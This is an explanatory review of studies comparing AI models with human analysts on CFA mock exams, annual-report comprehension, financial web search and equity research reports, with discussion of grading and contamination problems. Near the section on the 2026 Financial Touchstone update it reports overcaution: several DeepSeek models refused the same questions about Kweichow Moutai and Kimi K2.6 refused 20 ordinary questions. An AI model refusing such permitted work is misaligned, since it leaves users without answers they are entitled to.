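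Most of the remaining errors were not in calculation. GPT-5 made no mistakes on quantitative methods at Level I or Level II, but it got 17% of the Level II ethics questions wrong. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 46% of them wrong, and either would have failed under the 50% rule for each topic with two more wrong answers on ethics.

One of GPT-5's errors involved an analyst and his supervisor who built a portfolio model for their own use. They showed it to their employer, who had no need for it, then sold it to a pension manager and told the employer about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules because they lacked prior written consent. According to the answer key, neither had broken the rules, because they had kept the firm informed and offered it the model first. GPT-5 identified the relevant rules but gave too little weight to the order of events.

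### Results from 2026

The newest scores by level come from Lin and colleagues, who reported in August 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.0% on Level I questions, 71.7% on Level II and 77.8% on Level III. The older Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored higher at every level the previous December.

Part of the reason is that many of the 2026 questions had lost the case or table they refer to, which matters most at the levels that depend on cases. But even complete mock exams differ greatly in difficulty. Three studies tested GPT-4o on Level II with direct answers or only a brief explanation. It scored 71.6% in the study by Patel and colleagues, 59.6% in the one by Yao and colleagues and 56.8% in the 2026 test. The first two used the institute's own material, yet GPT-4o comfortably passed one and narrowly missed the assumed pass mark in the other. Scores from different mock exams are therefore a poor guide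 to whether models have improved.

The 2026 test was entirely multiple-choice, even at Level III. No one appears to have published results for this year's models on a full Level III paper with written answers.

### From a pass to competence

Patel and colleagues conclude that reasoning models already have more expertise than a junior or mid-level analyst needs. No analysts took part in their study, so they are inferring ability at work from exam results.

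One objection is contamination. The mock exams were recent and behind a paywall, but the researchers accept that paraphrased versions may have reached the training data. Callanan and colleagues ran a memorisation test on their models in 2023 and found no sign of a problem. A rough calculation shows how much leakage it would take to overturn the newer results. Suppose that a model always gets leaked questions right and answers a share a of the others correctly. If a share c of the questions leaked, its score is

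c + (1 − c) × a.

If Gemini 3.0 Pro's true ability on Level I were only 70%, 92% of the questions would have to have leaked (c = 0.92) for it to score 97.6%. For GPT-5 on Level II, with a pass mark of 60%, the figure is about 86%. Leakage on that scale seems unlikely, especially as the best models also did very well on the newly published Japanese exams used by Sugiura and colleagues. A smaller amount could still have added a few points to the scores.

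The assumed pass marks matter less than they did in 2023. The lowest Level III average among the six reasoning models was GPT-5's 72.7% with direct answers, almost ten points above the assumed mark, and the margins at the other levels were wider. These models would fail the multiple-choice levels only if the institute's real pass marks were far higher than anyone has suggested. But whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o passes can still depend on the assumed mark.

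A more serious problem is that the exam was designed for people. Someone who passes Level III has usually spent years studying and often working in finance, and has picked up habits that no question tests, such as checking a figure that looks odd or asking a client what they meant. Employers can treat the pass as a sign of those habits because people who pass tend to have them. Nobody has shown that this is true of language models, and there is some evidence that it is not. Claude Fable 5 came close to full marks on the Japanese exams but did much worse than even junior analysts at building valuation workbooks. Those were not CFA exams, and building workbooks is only one kind of work, but the contrast is evidence against the idea that exam results predict how well a model will do the job.

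Michinori Kanokogi (2026), a charterholder, recalls in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?* that passing all three levels did not make him a good analyst. The curriculum is the profession's attempt to write down what its members need to know. He thinks models have now mastered that material but lack the knowledge nobody has written down, such as which of a management team's claims to doubt.

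Level III's written answers arguably do test applied judgement, because a candidate has to weigh a client's goals against the risks, choose a course and defend it. The wide spread of essay scores supports this, since a test of recall alone would probably have ranked the models much as the multiple-choice questions did. Knowledge still matters a lot. When Yao and colleagues supplied passages from the official curriculum, OpenAI's o1 improved from 79.1% to 87.7% on Level III multiple-choice questions, and most of its remaining errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge.

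Written answers also test judgement under favourable conditions, because someone has already chosen the facts and the question. An analyst writing a research report has to choose these first. *RealFin* (2026) tested part of this difference by removing necessary conditions from CFA questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the altered English questions, at 89.6%, so models may cope with missing information better than this difference suggests, at least in short exercises. Models trained specially for finance did worst overall.

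The CFA Institute accepts that models can be useful but wants people to remain in charge. Chris Wiese, its managing director for education, said in the institute's announcement of the August 2025 Level I results that professionals must "challenge, validate, and interpret AI outputs", especially in complex or new situations. A February 2026 post on the institute's blog, *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins*, states that AI can pass all three levels. An earlier post, *AI Can Pass the CFA Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025), describes the exam as the kind of task at which AI should excel, because it covers a well-defined body of knowledge. Blog posts give their authors' opinions, not the institute's official view. The institute also has a stake in the question, since its qualification would lose value if employers decided that a model with a passing score could replace a charterholder.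 Its case for human judgement is consistent with the workbook results, but the exams provide little evidence for it, because no study has compared charterholders and models on the same written papers.

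## Finding and reading facts in company reports

Unlike exam candidates, analysts have to find most of the facts themselves, often in an annual report of several hundred pages. Two studies compared people and models on this kind of work in 2025, and models did better in one and people in the other. In Financial Touchstone, which asked about annual reports that the researcher supplied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% of the questions correctly and people 82.8% (University of St. Gallen, *New Benchmark shows*, 2025). *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could find the answers on the open web. The best system scored 68.9% on global markets, 6.1 points below financial experts, and on Greater China markets every system was more than 34 points below them.

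Together, the results only partly support the conclusion that models read company reports better than people do but are worse at finding information. The studies tested different people on different questions, and many of the failures to find information came from the search tools used with the models.

### From question to answer

To answer one FinSearchComp question, a system must work out how the share of Johnson & Johnson's revenue from outside the United States changed in each year from 2022 to 2024. It has to find the right documents, which must also cover 2021 because the 2022 change is measured from that year. It then has to find the table that splits revenue by region, read the right figures from it, and do the calculation. A system that gets each of these four steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will answer only about 81% of such questions correctly (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

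*LEDGER* (2026), a test built from 4,999 annual reports, points out that companies report the same quantity under different labels and scales. This makes the figures harder to read correctly. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, states its revenue in crores, an Indian unit of ten million. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), eight of 20 models gave the wrong answer when asked for the company's 2022 revenue.

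The correct answer can also be disputed. Only two of the 20 models gave the expected answer to a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The answer key listed five areas that the company had chosen for growth, such as skin care and plant-based foods, while most models' answers centred on its three reporting divisions. In accounting, "segment" normally means a reporting division, so some of the other 18 models may have given a better answer than the key.

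### People and models in Financial Touchstone

Jan Spörer, a doctoral student at St. Gallen, built the 2025 test, which has 2,878 questions on 480 annual reports, and ran eleven models on it. The six questions per report cover revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial figures, business segments and the company's legal form.

The people were annotators who worked on the task full-time for several weeks, without time pressure, and were told to check every answer against the report. Their score of 82.8% is best treated as a baseline for careful readers. Spörer regards it as an upper limit for analysts, who work to tighter deadlines, but that is doubtful because he does not describe the annotators as finance professionals and some of their mistakes look like inexperience. Some skipped the page on which a company summarises its key figures and went straight to the financial statements.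 They could also easily confuse a division's figures with those of the whole company.

In the set-up that Spörer documents for the 2026 version, a search program cuts each report into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the model the five that best match the question. An average report has about 168,000 tokens, so the model sees roughly 3% of it. The model cannot ask for another page, whereas a person who finds half a table can scroll up to look for the rest.

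About two thirds of the errors in the 2025 test came from failures to retrieve the relevant information. In a follow-up study, the researchers replaced the simple search with GraphRAG, a method in which a language model turns the report into a map of connected facts and then summarises each group of related facts. According to the University of St. Gallen, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but also raised the rate at which it made unsupported claims, or hallucinations, by 6.1 points.

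### The 2026 update

In August 2026 Spörer published a new version of the test, in which the top score was 88.4%. The earlier figure of 91.6% came from a different test, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | 480 | 495 |
| Questions | 2,878 | 2,967 |
| Models | 11 | 20 |
| Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91.6% | Claude Opus 4.6, 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy | 91.6% | 76.6% |
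| Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate | 3.2% | 0.08% |
| People's accuracy | 82.8% | 82.8%, carried over from 2025 |

Spörer reworded all six questions, completed 67 reference answers and removed unsupported claims from another 15. He also gave the LLM judge much stricter instructions. For example, an answer about key figures now has to include at least 60% of the figures in the reference answer, including all the headline ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15 points lower on the new version, much more likely because the test changed than because the model got worse. Its hallucination rate also fell, probably partly because the judge now counts a misread table as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination.

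Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (86.7%) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (83.5%) all scored above the human baseline of 82.8%. But that baseline comes from the old questions and marking. As a check, two annotators independently answered 46 questions, and Spörer found the results consistent with the baseline. With so few questions, the standard error is about 5.6 points, so a fall in human accuracy as large as Claude's lead could easily have gone undetected.

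There is a bigger problem with the comparison. The models' scores leave out the questions for which the search program failed to supply enough information, whereas the people had to find everything themselves and their score counts all their failures. The published figures allow a rough correction. The search failed on 575 of the 2,967 questions, or 19.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4% of the others correctly and about 12.5% of those 575, so its score on the whole test was roughly

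0.806 × 88.4 + 0.194 × 12.5 ≈ 74%.

That is about 9 points below the people's score, and no other model in the update did better by this measure. The 2025 score of 91.6% probably also left out search failures. If the search had failed as often then, even a model that read every supplied passage perfectly would have scored only about 83% on the whole test.

Claude Opus 4.6 also graded 16 of the 20 models, including itself. Independent judges re-marked a sample of 100 answers and disagreed with 6% to 11% of the original grades. This disagreement rate is higher than the 5.6-point gap between Claude and the human baseline, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

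Some models may also have been trained on the answers, since Spoerer (2025), in *FinancialTouchstone Dataset*, made the first version's questions and answers free to download in November 2025. The 2026 results suggest that any effect was small. Across all 20 models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 12.0% when the search failed to find sufficient passages, and models that had memorised the answers would have depended much less on those passages. Kimi K2.6 and three other models that Spörer tested last scored 20% to 29% without sufficient passages, which was better than most. He thinks they made better use of partial information, but he cannot rule out that answers had leaked or that the newer judge used to grade these models affected their scores.

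Retrieval caused 48.9% of the failures in the update, compared with about two thirds in 2025. Spörer attributes part of the lower share to the larger number of models with weak comprehension. Refusals were rarer, but three DeepSeek models declined the same five questions about the Chinese drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's service and answered all of them through another provider, so a bank would need to test the exact service it plans to use.

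### Reading without the search

Stronger evidence that models read accounts well comes from financial spreading, a narrower task that doesn't require searching a long report. An underwriter copies figures from a borrower's accounts into a lender's standard format and calculates the measures needed for a credit decision. *FinSpread-Bench* (Klees and Eber, 2026) tested this on 84 documents with 1,312 fields to fill in. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the expected value in 96.5% of fields, and human underwriters did so in about 89%.

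The people made typing mistakes, ignored notes to the accounts and applied the lender's guidelines inconsistently. The best system's remaining errors were mostly correct figures put in the wrong place, such as long-term debt classed as short-term. Removing its calculator lowered its score only to 94.0%.

The test comes from Taktile, which sells software for such decisions. Klees and Eber do not report how many underwriters took part or how long they had. The result also depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched only 34.1% of fields, largely because 59.5% of its outputs were incomplete.

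### Searching the open web

FinSearchComp has 337 questions on global markets and 298 on Greater China, in English and Chinese. Each has an objective answer, usually with a margin for rounding or small differences between data providers. Seventy finance professionals wrote and checked the questions, and 50 financial experts who had not helped build the test answered them with search tools. Hu and colleagues say an analyst typically takes one to two minutes to find a live price, five to ten minutes to find a single past figure and 15 to 60 minutes to answer a complex historical question. They do not report how long the participants took.

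The researchers tested 21 systems in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 did best on global markets, and ByteDance's DouBao did best on Greater China. Most of the researchers work for ByteDance, which could have affected the ranking of the systems but hardly the comparison with people, since DouBao also did far worse than the people did.

| Type of question | Experts, global | Grok 4, global | Gap | Experts, China | DouBao, China | Gap |
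|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live prices | 100.0 | 87.3 | 12.7 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 11.7 |
| Single past figures | 73.3 | 68.1 | 5.2 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 25.1 |
| Complex historical questions | 51.4 | 51.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 11.4 | 65.3 |
| Average | 75.0 | 68.9 | 6.1 | 88.3 | 54.2 | 34.1 |

About 70% of the gap on global questions comes from those about live prices, such as Starbucks' latest opening price. These are the easiest questions for people, but a model needs a current source to answer them, and models without search scored zero or close to it. Grok 4 was level with the experts on the complex global questions.

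Grok 4 may have matched the experts partly because they were a weak baseline. Most systems did better on the complex global questions than on the complex Chinese ones, but the experts scored 25 points lower on the global ones. They may have known Chinese markets and databases better. If so, analysts who specialise in Western markets would have set a higher standard for Grok 4.

Tools explain much of the gap on live prices but little of the gap on complex questions. For the models that Hu and colleagues tested both with and without web search, search raised scores by an average of 40.8 points on live prices, 29.0 on single past figures and 8.1 on complex questions. Financial data plugins, which connect a model directly to databases of prices and accounts, followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.3% on live prices on its developer's website and 69.2% on a platform with such a plugin,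 but it scored about 14% on complex questions on both.

Complex questions often require a table of data that no single web page contains. To find the month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 index rose most, a system needs the index's change for each of the 184 months. A search engine returns articles about large rises, which may leave out the largest. Systems also made errors after finding a good source, such as confusing an opening price with a closing price. They used old figures, mixed up currencies or took numbers from news stories when the company's own filing had the detail they needed.

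An LLM judge marked the answers and agreed with human checkers about 95% of the time. Agreement was lowest on live prices, at about 92%, so marking error could explain some of the 12.7-point gap there, but it cannot explain the 65.3-point gap on complex Chinese questions.

### Agents in November 2026

The systems in both comparisons are now old. The most recent scores for similar work are from Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests financial analysts' research tasks. On version 2.1, as of 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. Fable took an average of three and a half minutes and cost $4.83 per question. A much cheaper model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, scored 67.54% at $0.18 per question.

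The leaderboard lists only models and has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether an analyst would do better or worse than Fable.

Progress across versions is also hard to measure. OpenAI's o3 led the first version with 48.3%, according to The Decoder. The top score has since risen by 21 points, but some of that increase comes from changes to the test. Three models that appear on both version 2.1 and an archived version from Vals AI score about 7 to 8 points higher on version 2.1. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scores 49.87% on the archived version and 56.84% on version 2.1.

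### Marking each step

*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, June 2026) marks the whole derivation of an answer, so that a bank can tell whether an agent opened the wrong filing or divided by the wrong number, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Its 928 questions come from 52 finance specialists, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors. Each question has a reference answer and a rubric that divides the work into small steps, with 15,656 criteria in total.

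One question asks how much the subscription revenue of the online-learning company Udemy's business division would grow in a year under certain assumptions. The agent has to find the current annual figure, $527.20 million, and the share of revenue that the company retains from large customers, 97%. The question itself supplies $25 million of new business. The calculation is

527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38,

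which is $9.18 million more than the starting figure, or growth of 1.74%.

The rubric has nine criteria worth 30 points in total, including ten for the final answer. Suppose one agent gets everything right until the last step, where it divides the growth by the new revenue, $536.38 million. It answers 1.71% and earns 20 points. Another agent takes the wrong retention rate from the report, which makes every figure calculated from it wrong. It earns about four points, for the starting figure, the new business and the decision to add that business to the retained revenue. Marking only the final answer would give both agents zero, even though a reviewer could correct the first agent's mistake in seconds.

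Ten models attempted the questions with web search, a tool for finding US company filings and a program for calculations. The best earned 58.8% of the rubric points on average, while no model got more than 45% of the final answers right. Every model scored higher on the rubric than on final answers, by an average of 16 percentage points, because the rubric gives partial credit for unfinished or mistaken work. The rubric score is therefore not the share of answers an analyst could use.

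The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.7 points higher than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on final-answer accuracy but 2.3 points lower on the rubric. Either its correct answers showed fewer steps or its wrong answers earned less partial credit. Missing steps would matter to a reviewer who has to check the work, even when the final number is right.

The models scored lowest on calculation, but these scores also reflect earlier mistakes. The rubrics usually require an exact result, so a wrong figure taken from a filing loses points again in the calculation. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at attempts in which the agent had found every required figure and chosen every definition correctly. On these attempts, the models' calculation scores were fairly close together. Stronger and weaker models differed mostly in how often they got all the figures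 and definitions right. Financial Touchstone also showed the importance of finding the right information, although Wang and colleagues' agents ran their own searches and could try again.

Choosing a definition can matter as much as finding a figure. In another question, the agent must determine whether the software company Dayforce's adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million is overstated if spending on software development counts as a real cost. It is, by $90.1 million. The subtraction is simple, but the agent first has to check what management had already left out of the adjusted figure to avoid counting the same cost twice.

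These scores are a poor guide to how agents would handle everyday questions. Rogo, the company behind the test, let authors submit a question only if its in-house agent and at least one other leading system had failed it. The study compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show how they compare with human experts.

The answer key may also contain mistakes. In *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, theagenticanalyst reports problems in 12% of the public questions, including reference answers that contradict their own inputs. The writer is a former hedge fund analyst who describes himself as a competitor, which is a reason for caution. Rogo has published 50 questions, so the claim covers about six, and other analysts can check it.

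## Research reports written by professionals and by AI agents

An analyst writing a research report must find the right figures, decide which facts matter, forecast from them and defend a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. Two studies from 2026 scored professionals and AI agents on such work. Professionals scored higher in both, by about half a point on a four-point scale in one and by 3.4 points out of 100 in the other. However, chance could explain the second gap, and language models did the grading in both studies. In OpenAI's GDPval, which relies mainly on human graders, the best models now match or beat professionals in more than four out of five comparisons, but that figure covers 44 occupations, only five of which are in the finance sector.

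### Giving people and agents the same assignment

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), from JPMorganChase's AI research group, made the more direct comparison. It started with 100 professional reports on 25 large US companies in information technology, finance and health care. Two research firms, which the paper calls Firm A and Firm B, had each published one report on every company before its first-quarter results for fiscal 2025 and another before its second-quarter results. Four agents then wrote reports on the same companies as of nearly the same dates. The agents were the "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity, which search the web repeatedly and combine what they find into a long document. They ran on the 2025 models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Sonar Reasoning.

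Analysts know their employer's house format, but an agent needs it supplied in the prompt. For *FinResearchBench* (2025), an earlier comparison with 20 institutional reports, researchers asked three agents to write about each report's topic. Haque and colleagues had o3 derive a detailed template from each firm's reports and put it in the prompt, because in early trials this produced fuller reports than a short request.

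The agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, and in some cases after the company had announced its results. They were prompted to ignore later information, and nearly all their citations were to earlier sources. An agent could still have used later news without citing it. This would be look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecaster on events it already knows, and it would make the agents look more capable than they are.

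GPT-5 then graded the reports as poor, fair, good or excellent (1 to 4) on four dimensions:

- Comprehensiveness: whether the report covers the expected sections and the measures that matter in the industry, such as a bank's net interest margin.
- Coherence: whether the text, tables and assumptions agree and form one argument.
- Assumption quality: whether the inputs to the forecasts are explicit, justified and tested against alternatives.
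- Analytical depth: whether the report explains causes, deals with uncertainty and draws conclusions that an investor can use.

The researchers chose GPT-5 because its grades matched those of human experts 80% of the time, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the eight experts graded only reports by agents, so this check provides no evidence that GPT-5 grades professionals' reports as an expert would.

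### A criterion that checks a fact and one that checks judgement

One agent's report on a bank assumed that revenue would grow by 8% a year from 2022 to 2029. The table in the same report had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250.0 billion over those seven years, which is a yearly growth rate of

(250.0 / 128.7)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 9.9%.

At 8%, revenue in 2029 would be only about $220.6 billion. Graders can confirm the contradiction with a calculator, so they have no reason to disagree about it. GPT-5's instructions also capped the coherence rating at "fair" for any report with an unexplained contradiction of this kind, however good the rest of it was.

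The quality of assumptions is harder to grade. A professional report on Apple projected that iPhone revenue would grow by 6% a year for five years, mostly from selling more phones and partly from modest price rises. One grader might reasonably call this well justified because it separates growth in volume from growth in price. Another might just as reasonably point out that iPhone revenue had barely moved between 2023 ($200.6 billion) and 2024 ($201.2 billion), and ask why more people would start buying iPhones. An agent's report assumed total growth of 4% a year and added only that services would grow at a high single-digit rate and hardware slowly. Most graders would probably find that weaker, but they could easily differ on whether it deserves one grade less or two.

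### Where the professionals were ahead

Google's agent had the highest overall grade of the four on both firms' templates. The table compares it with the professionals.

| Dimension | Firm A | Google's agent, A's template | Gap | Firm B | Google's agent, B's template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 2.73 | 2.09 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Coherence | 3.00 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.92 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
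| Assumption quality | 1.91 | 2.00 | −0.09 | 1.64 | 1.80 | −0.16 |
| Analytical depth | 3.73 | 3.00 | 0.73 | 2.28 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| Overall | 2.84 | 2.31 | 0.53 | 1.96 | 1.78 | 0.18 |

The gap between professionals and agents is widest on coherence for both firms. One agent's report assumed operating margins of 32% to 34% in its valuation, but its forecast table had margins above 35% for 2028 and 2029. Haque and colleagues found almost no such contradictions in the professionals' reports. They suspect that agents research each section separately and don't check that the sections agree. If so, better software around the model might fix much of the problem without improving the model's financial reasoning.

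The gap in depth is closer to what people usually mean by judgement. One professional report valued a company at $175 a share if antitrust action damaged its search business and at $266 if it kept its dominance. An agent's report gave a single price target of $210. An investor who thinks the antitrust case is serious can use the two valuations to see how much it matters, but can't work this out from the agent's single target.

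Google's agent scored slightly higher than the professionals on assumption quality. This is surprising because Haque and colleagues read the reports themselves and praised the professionals for arguing their assumptions well and routinely including scenario analysis, but GPT-5 graded those assumptions below "fair" on average. Either the examples in the paper are better than the typical professional report, or GPT-5 missed some of the strengths the researchers saw.

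### The effect of the template

The professionals' score of 2.84 comes from Firm A alone. Firm B's analysts averaged 1.96, lower than all four agents when the agents used Firm A's template (2.02 to 2.31). Each agent scored 0.44 to 0.53 points lower with Firm B's template. The template therefore made about as much difference as whether a professional or an agent wrote the report.

Part of the reason may be that the grading instructions suit Firm A. They list the sections a complete report should have, including a company's "economic moat" (its lasting competitive advantage), the arguments of bulls and bears, and how management uses capital. An agent's report written to Firm A's template has almost the same sections. Firm B's reports are narrower and forecast only revenue and earnings per share. The list of sections cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents' grades fell more for coherence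 and depth than for comprehensiveness, perhaps because a thinner template leaves less room for an argument.

The larger gap, 0.53, may also be based on very few reports. If GPT-5 gave each report one whole-number grade, 25 or 50 reports could not produce an average of 2.73. All of Firm A's averages fit a sample of 11, and most of the agents' averages on that template fit a sample of ten. The figures for Firm B fit a sample of 25. If these sample sizes are right, the larger gap is less reliable than the gap of 0.18.

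### What a high grade leaves out

GPT-5 was instructed to grade each report using only what the report contained, so a false figure might not lower its grade if the report used the figure consistently. Haque and colleagues checked facts separately by having other models compare the agents' claims with the web pages they cited. With Firm A's template, the cited pages supported 86.0% of the claims by OpenAI's agent, 75.6% of Perplexity's, 69.6% of Google's and 53.2% of xAI's. Google's agent ranked third on this check, although its reports had the best grades. One agent wrote that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited gave the date as 3 November.

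The professionals' reports seldom cite sources, so a model searched the web for evidence on each claim. It confirmed 75.9% of Firm A's claims and marked 4.7% as wrong, some only because of rounding or conflicting sources. These percentages can't be compared with the agents' because support is easier to find somewhere on the web than on one particular page.

High grades did not mean good advice either. Over six months, share prices moved in the direction of Firm A's buy and sell recommendations 53.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for Firm B, whose reports had much lower grades. The agents that followed Firm A's template were right between 61.8% and 76.9% of the time. These percentages are rough, because they leave out "hold" recommendations and the paper gives two different figures for OpenAI's agent (76.9% and 66.7%). Still, they are reason to doubt that a high grade for quality means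 an investor would profit.

The forecasts of company results are also mixed. Error is the difference between forecast and outcome, as a percentage of the average of the two. The overall error was 17.1% for Firm A and 17.5% for xAI's agent. Firm A was far more accurate on revenue (10.6% against 18.7%) and operating income (5.3% against 19.3%), but far less accurate on free cash flow, the cash left after investment (51.9% against 12.6%).

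### Distilling a rubric from professional documents

A second study, published in August 2026, covers a wider range of work. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks in 20 financial roles, including writing a fund's quarterly report. For each task, they had a document written by a practitioner in that role. They gave the same assignment to three agents, OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qoder and Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers work for Alibaba Cloud.

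They built the rubrics from 1,723 public documents by practitioners in China's financial industry, with at least 20 documents for each of 57 roles. The work went roughly as follows:

1. A language model read each document and listed its structure, methods and professional conventions.
2. The researchers kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of a role's documents, to filter out individual authors' habits.
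3. They turned these features into criteria, mostly worth one or two points and at most five, and added penalties for serious failures.
4. They checked that different graders would apply each criterion in the same way, and revised or removed the ones that failed.

One criterion awards up to four points for listing four measures of an investment's risk and return: volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and beta. The method can also capture standards that no assignment mentions. For example, brokers' research reports always include a section on risks, so a report without one loses points even if the assignment didn't require it.

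Four LLM judges, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families, decided whether each piece of work met each criterion. They did this three times, and the researchers averaged the results. No finance practitioners graded the work.

| Who did the work | Tasks won | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 8 | 73.7 | 68.5–78.9 |
| Codex | 3 | 70.3 | 64.4–76.2 |
| Qoder | 2 | 70.2 | 65.6–74.7 |
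| Claude Code | 7 | 69.6 | 62.7–76.6 |

The professionals' lead over Codex is 3.4 points. The intervals imply standard errors of about 2.5 points for the professionals and 2.8 for Codex, so if the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(2.5² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.8.

The professionals' lead is smaller than its standard error, and the study would have needed nearly five times as many tasks to distinguish a gap of this size from chance. Since everyone did the same 20 tasks, a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the lead would be significant only if the correlation between the two sets of scores were above about 0.8. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the order as a ranking of these results and do not claim that professionals are better.

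The results list the agents but not the model versions they used, which makes the results hard to compare with other tests. Bias among the judges towards agents from their own companies seems to have had little effect. When the researchers excluded judges from the same companies as the agents, the professionals still came first, with a score of 74.0.

### How a rubric can favour people or models

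A rubric built from human work can favour people because it rewards professional convention. The 60% rule in FinProBench selects features that are common in professional documents, whether or not they are useful. If most brokers put their warnings in a separate section at the end, a report that had no such section but explained the main risk on its first page might serve the client better and still lose points.

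The professional's advantage is greatest when the rubric is based on the same document that is being graded. FinProBench has rubrics of this type, with 38 to 49 criteria for each task, but Wang and colleagues concede that a human win on them would be close to circular and used them only for internal checks. The scores in the table come from rubrics for the role as a whole, which the researchers distilled from other documents of the same kind. The professional's document was therefore not graded against itself, but the professional had still learned the same conventions as the people whose documents shaped the rubric.

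The pattern of results is consistent with some remaining bias. Professionals led on structure, compliance and presentation, where convention plausibly matters a lot, while Qoder led on analytical depth and risk disclosure. But professionals also led on data accuracy, which any employer would care about, and convention does not explain that lead.

For equity research, this bias may be small. Wang and colleagues also had a model write rubrics from the assignments alone, without professional documents. For 30 roles whose documents are common on the internet, including research reports, these rubrics covered 89.2% of the standards that the researchers found in a separate set of professional documents, compared with 90.7% for the distilled rubrics. If models have already learned the conventions of a research report, a rubric that rewards those conventions gives people little advantage. The concern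 is more serious for 27 more specialised roles, many of which use official or internal formats. There, the rubrics written from assignments alone covered 78.0% of the standards and the distilled rubrics covered 99.1%.

Rubrics can also favour models, because a long list of small criteria rewards complete coverage. An agent can add another section in very little time, while an analyst with a deadline concentrates on the two or three questions that decide the recommendation. For example, a rubric might have 40 one-point criteria for topics covered and one five-point criterion for a recommendation that follows from the evidence. An agent that covers 38 topics but reaches the wrong recommendation would score 38/45 (84%), while an analyst who covers 30 topics and gets the recommendation right would score 35/45 (78%).

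FinProBench partly protects against this. Some criteria award points only if the answer is consistent with earlier steps, and the researchers tried to remove overlapping criteria so that one feature would not earn points twice. These rules work best against failures that the rubric's author expected.

Haque and colleagues dealt with coverage differently. GPT-5 gave one grade for each dimension instead of adding up points, and strict limits stopped breadth from making up for serious faults. A report that repeated the same points in several sections lost a grade for comprehensiveness. To offset the advantage of following convention, the researchers gave the agents the professionals' templates. That probably made the comparison within each firm's format fairer, but it did not help Firm B, whose analysts had not written for a rubric that resembled a competitor's format.

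### Blind comparisons by professionals

A rubric's bias matters less if experienced people read both pieces of work and choose the better one. GDPval uses this method with unlabelled work. Its finance sector covers financial and investment analysts, financial managers, personal financial advisers, customer service representatives and financial services sales agents. The public set has five tasks for each occupation, or 25 for finance.

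Graders could still be influenced by presentation. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude came first, with 47.6% wins and ties averaged over all 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues give government, retail and wholesale trade as examples of sectors where the best models came close to parity, but finance is not among their examples. With only 25 tasks, a separate figure for finance could have a standard error of up to ten percentage points, even though each model's work on a task was compared nine times.

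A slightly worse memo and a dangerous recommendation also count as the same loss in a win rate. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", and about 29% were either "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23% of cases the reviewers disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

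Those results are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals' work, GPT-5.4 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. The professionals' work therefore won outright in about 15% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. These figures again cover all 44 occupations, and they come from a company that sells two of the four models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship, gives no GDPval results.

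Models do well in GDPval, whereas professionals led in both of the other studies. The age of the models explains some of this difference, since the agents in Deep FinResearch Bench ran on models from 2025. The assignments also differ. GDPval's prompts supply the full context, and the 2025 models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5's results fell because it struggled to work out the missing context. An analyst who starts a report on a company has to work out most of the context alone.

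### Newer systems and longer assignments

Financial research agents have changed since Haque and colleagues tested them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, from September 2026, describes a product that combines GPT-6 Astra with built-in financial data, so it depends less on web searches than the earlier agents did. No one appears to have compared its reports with professional equity research, so the 0.53-point gap is best read as a result about 2025 systems.

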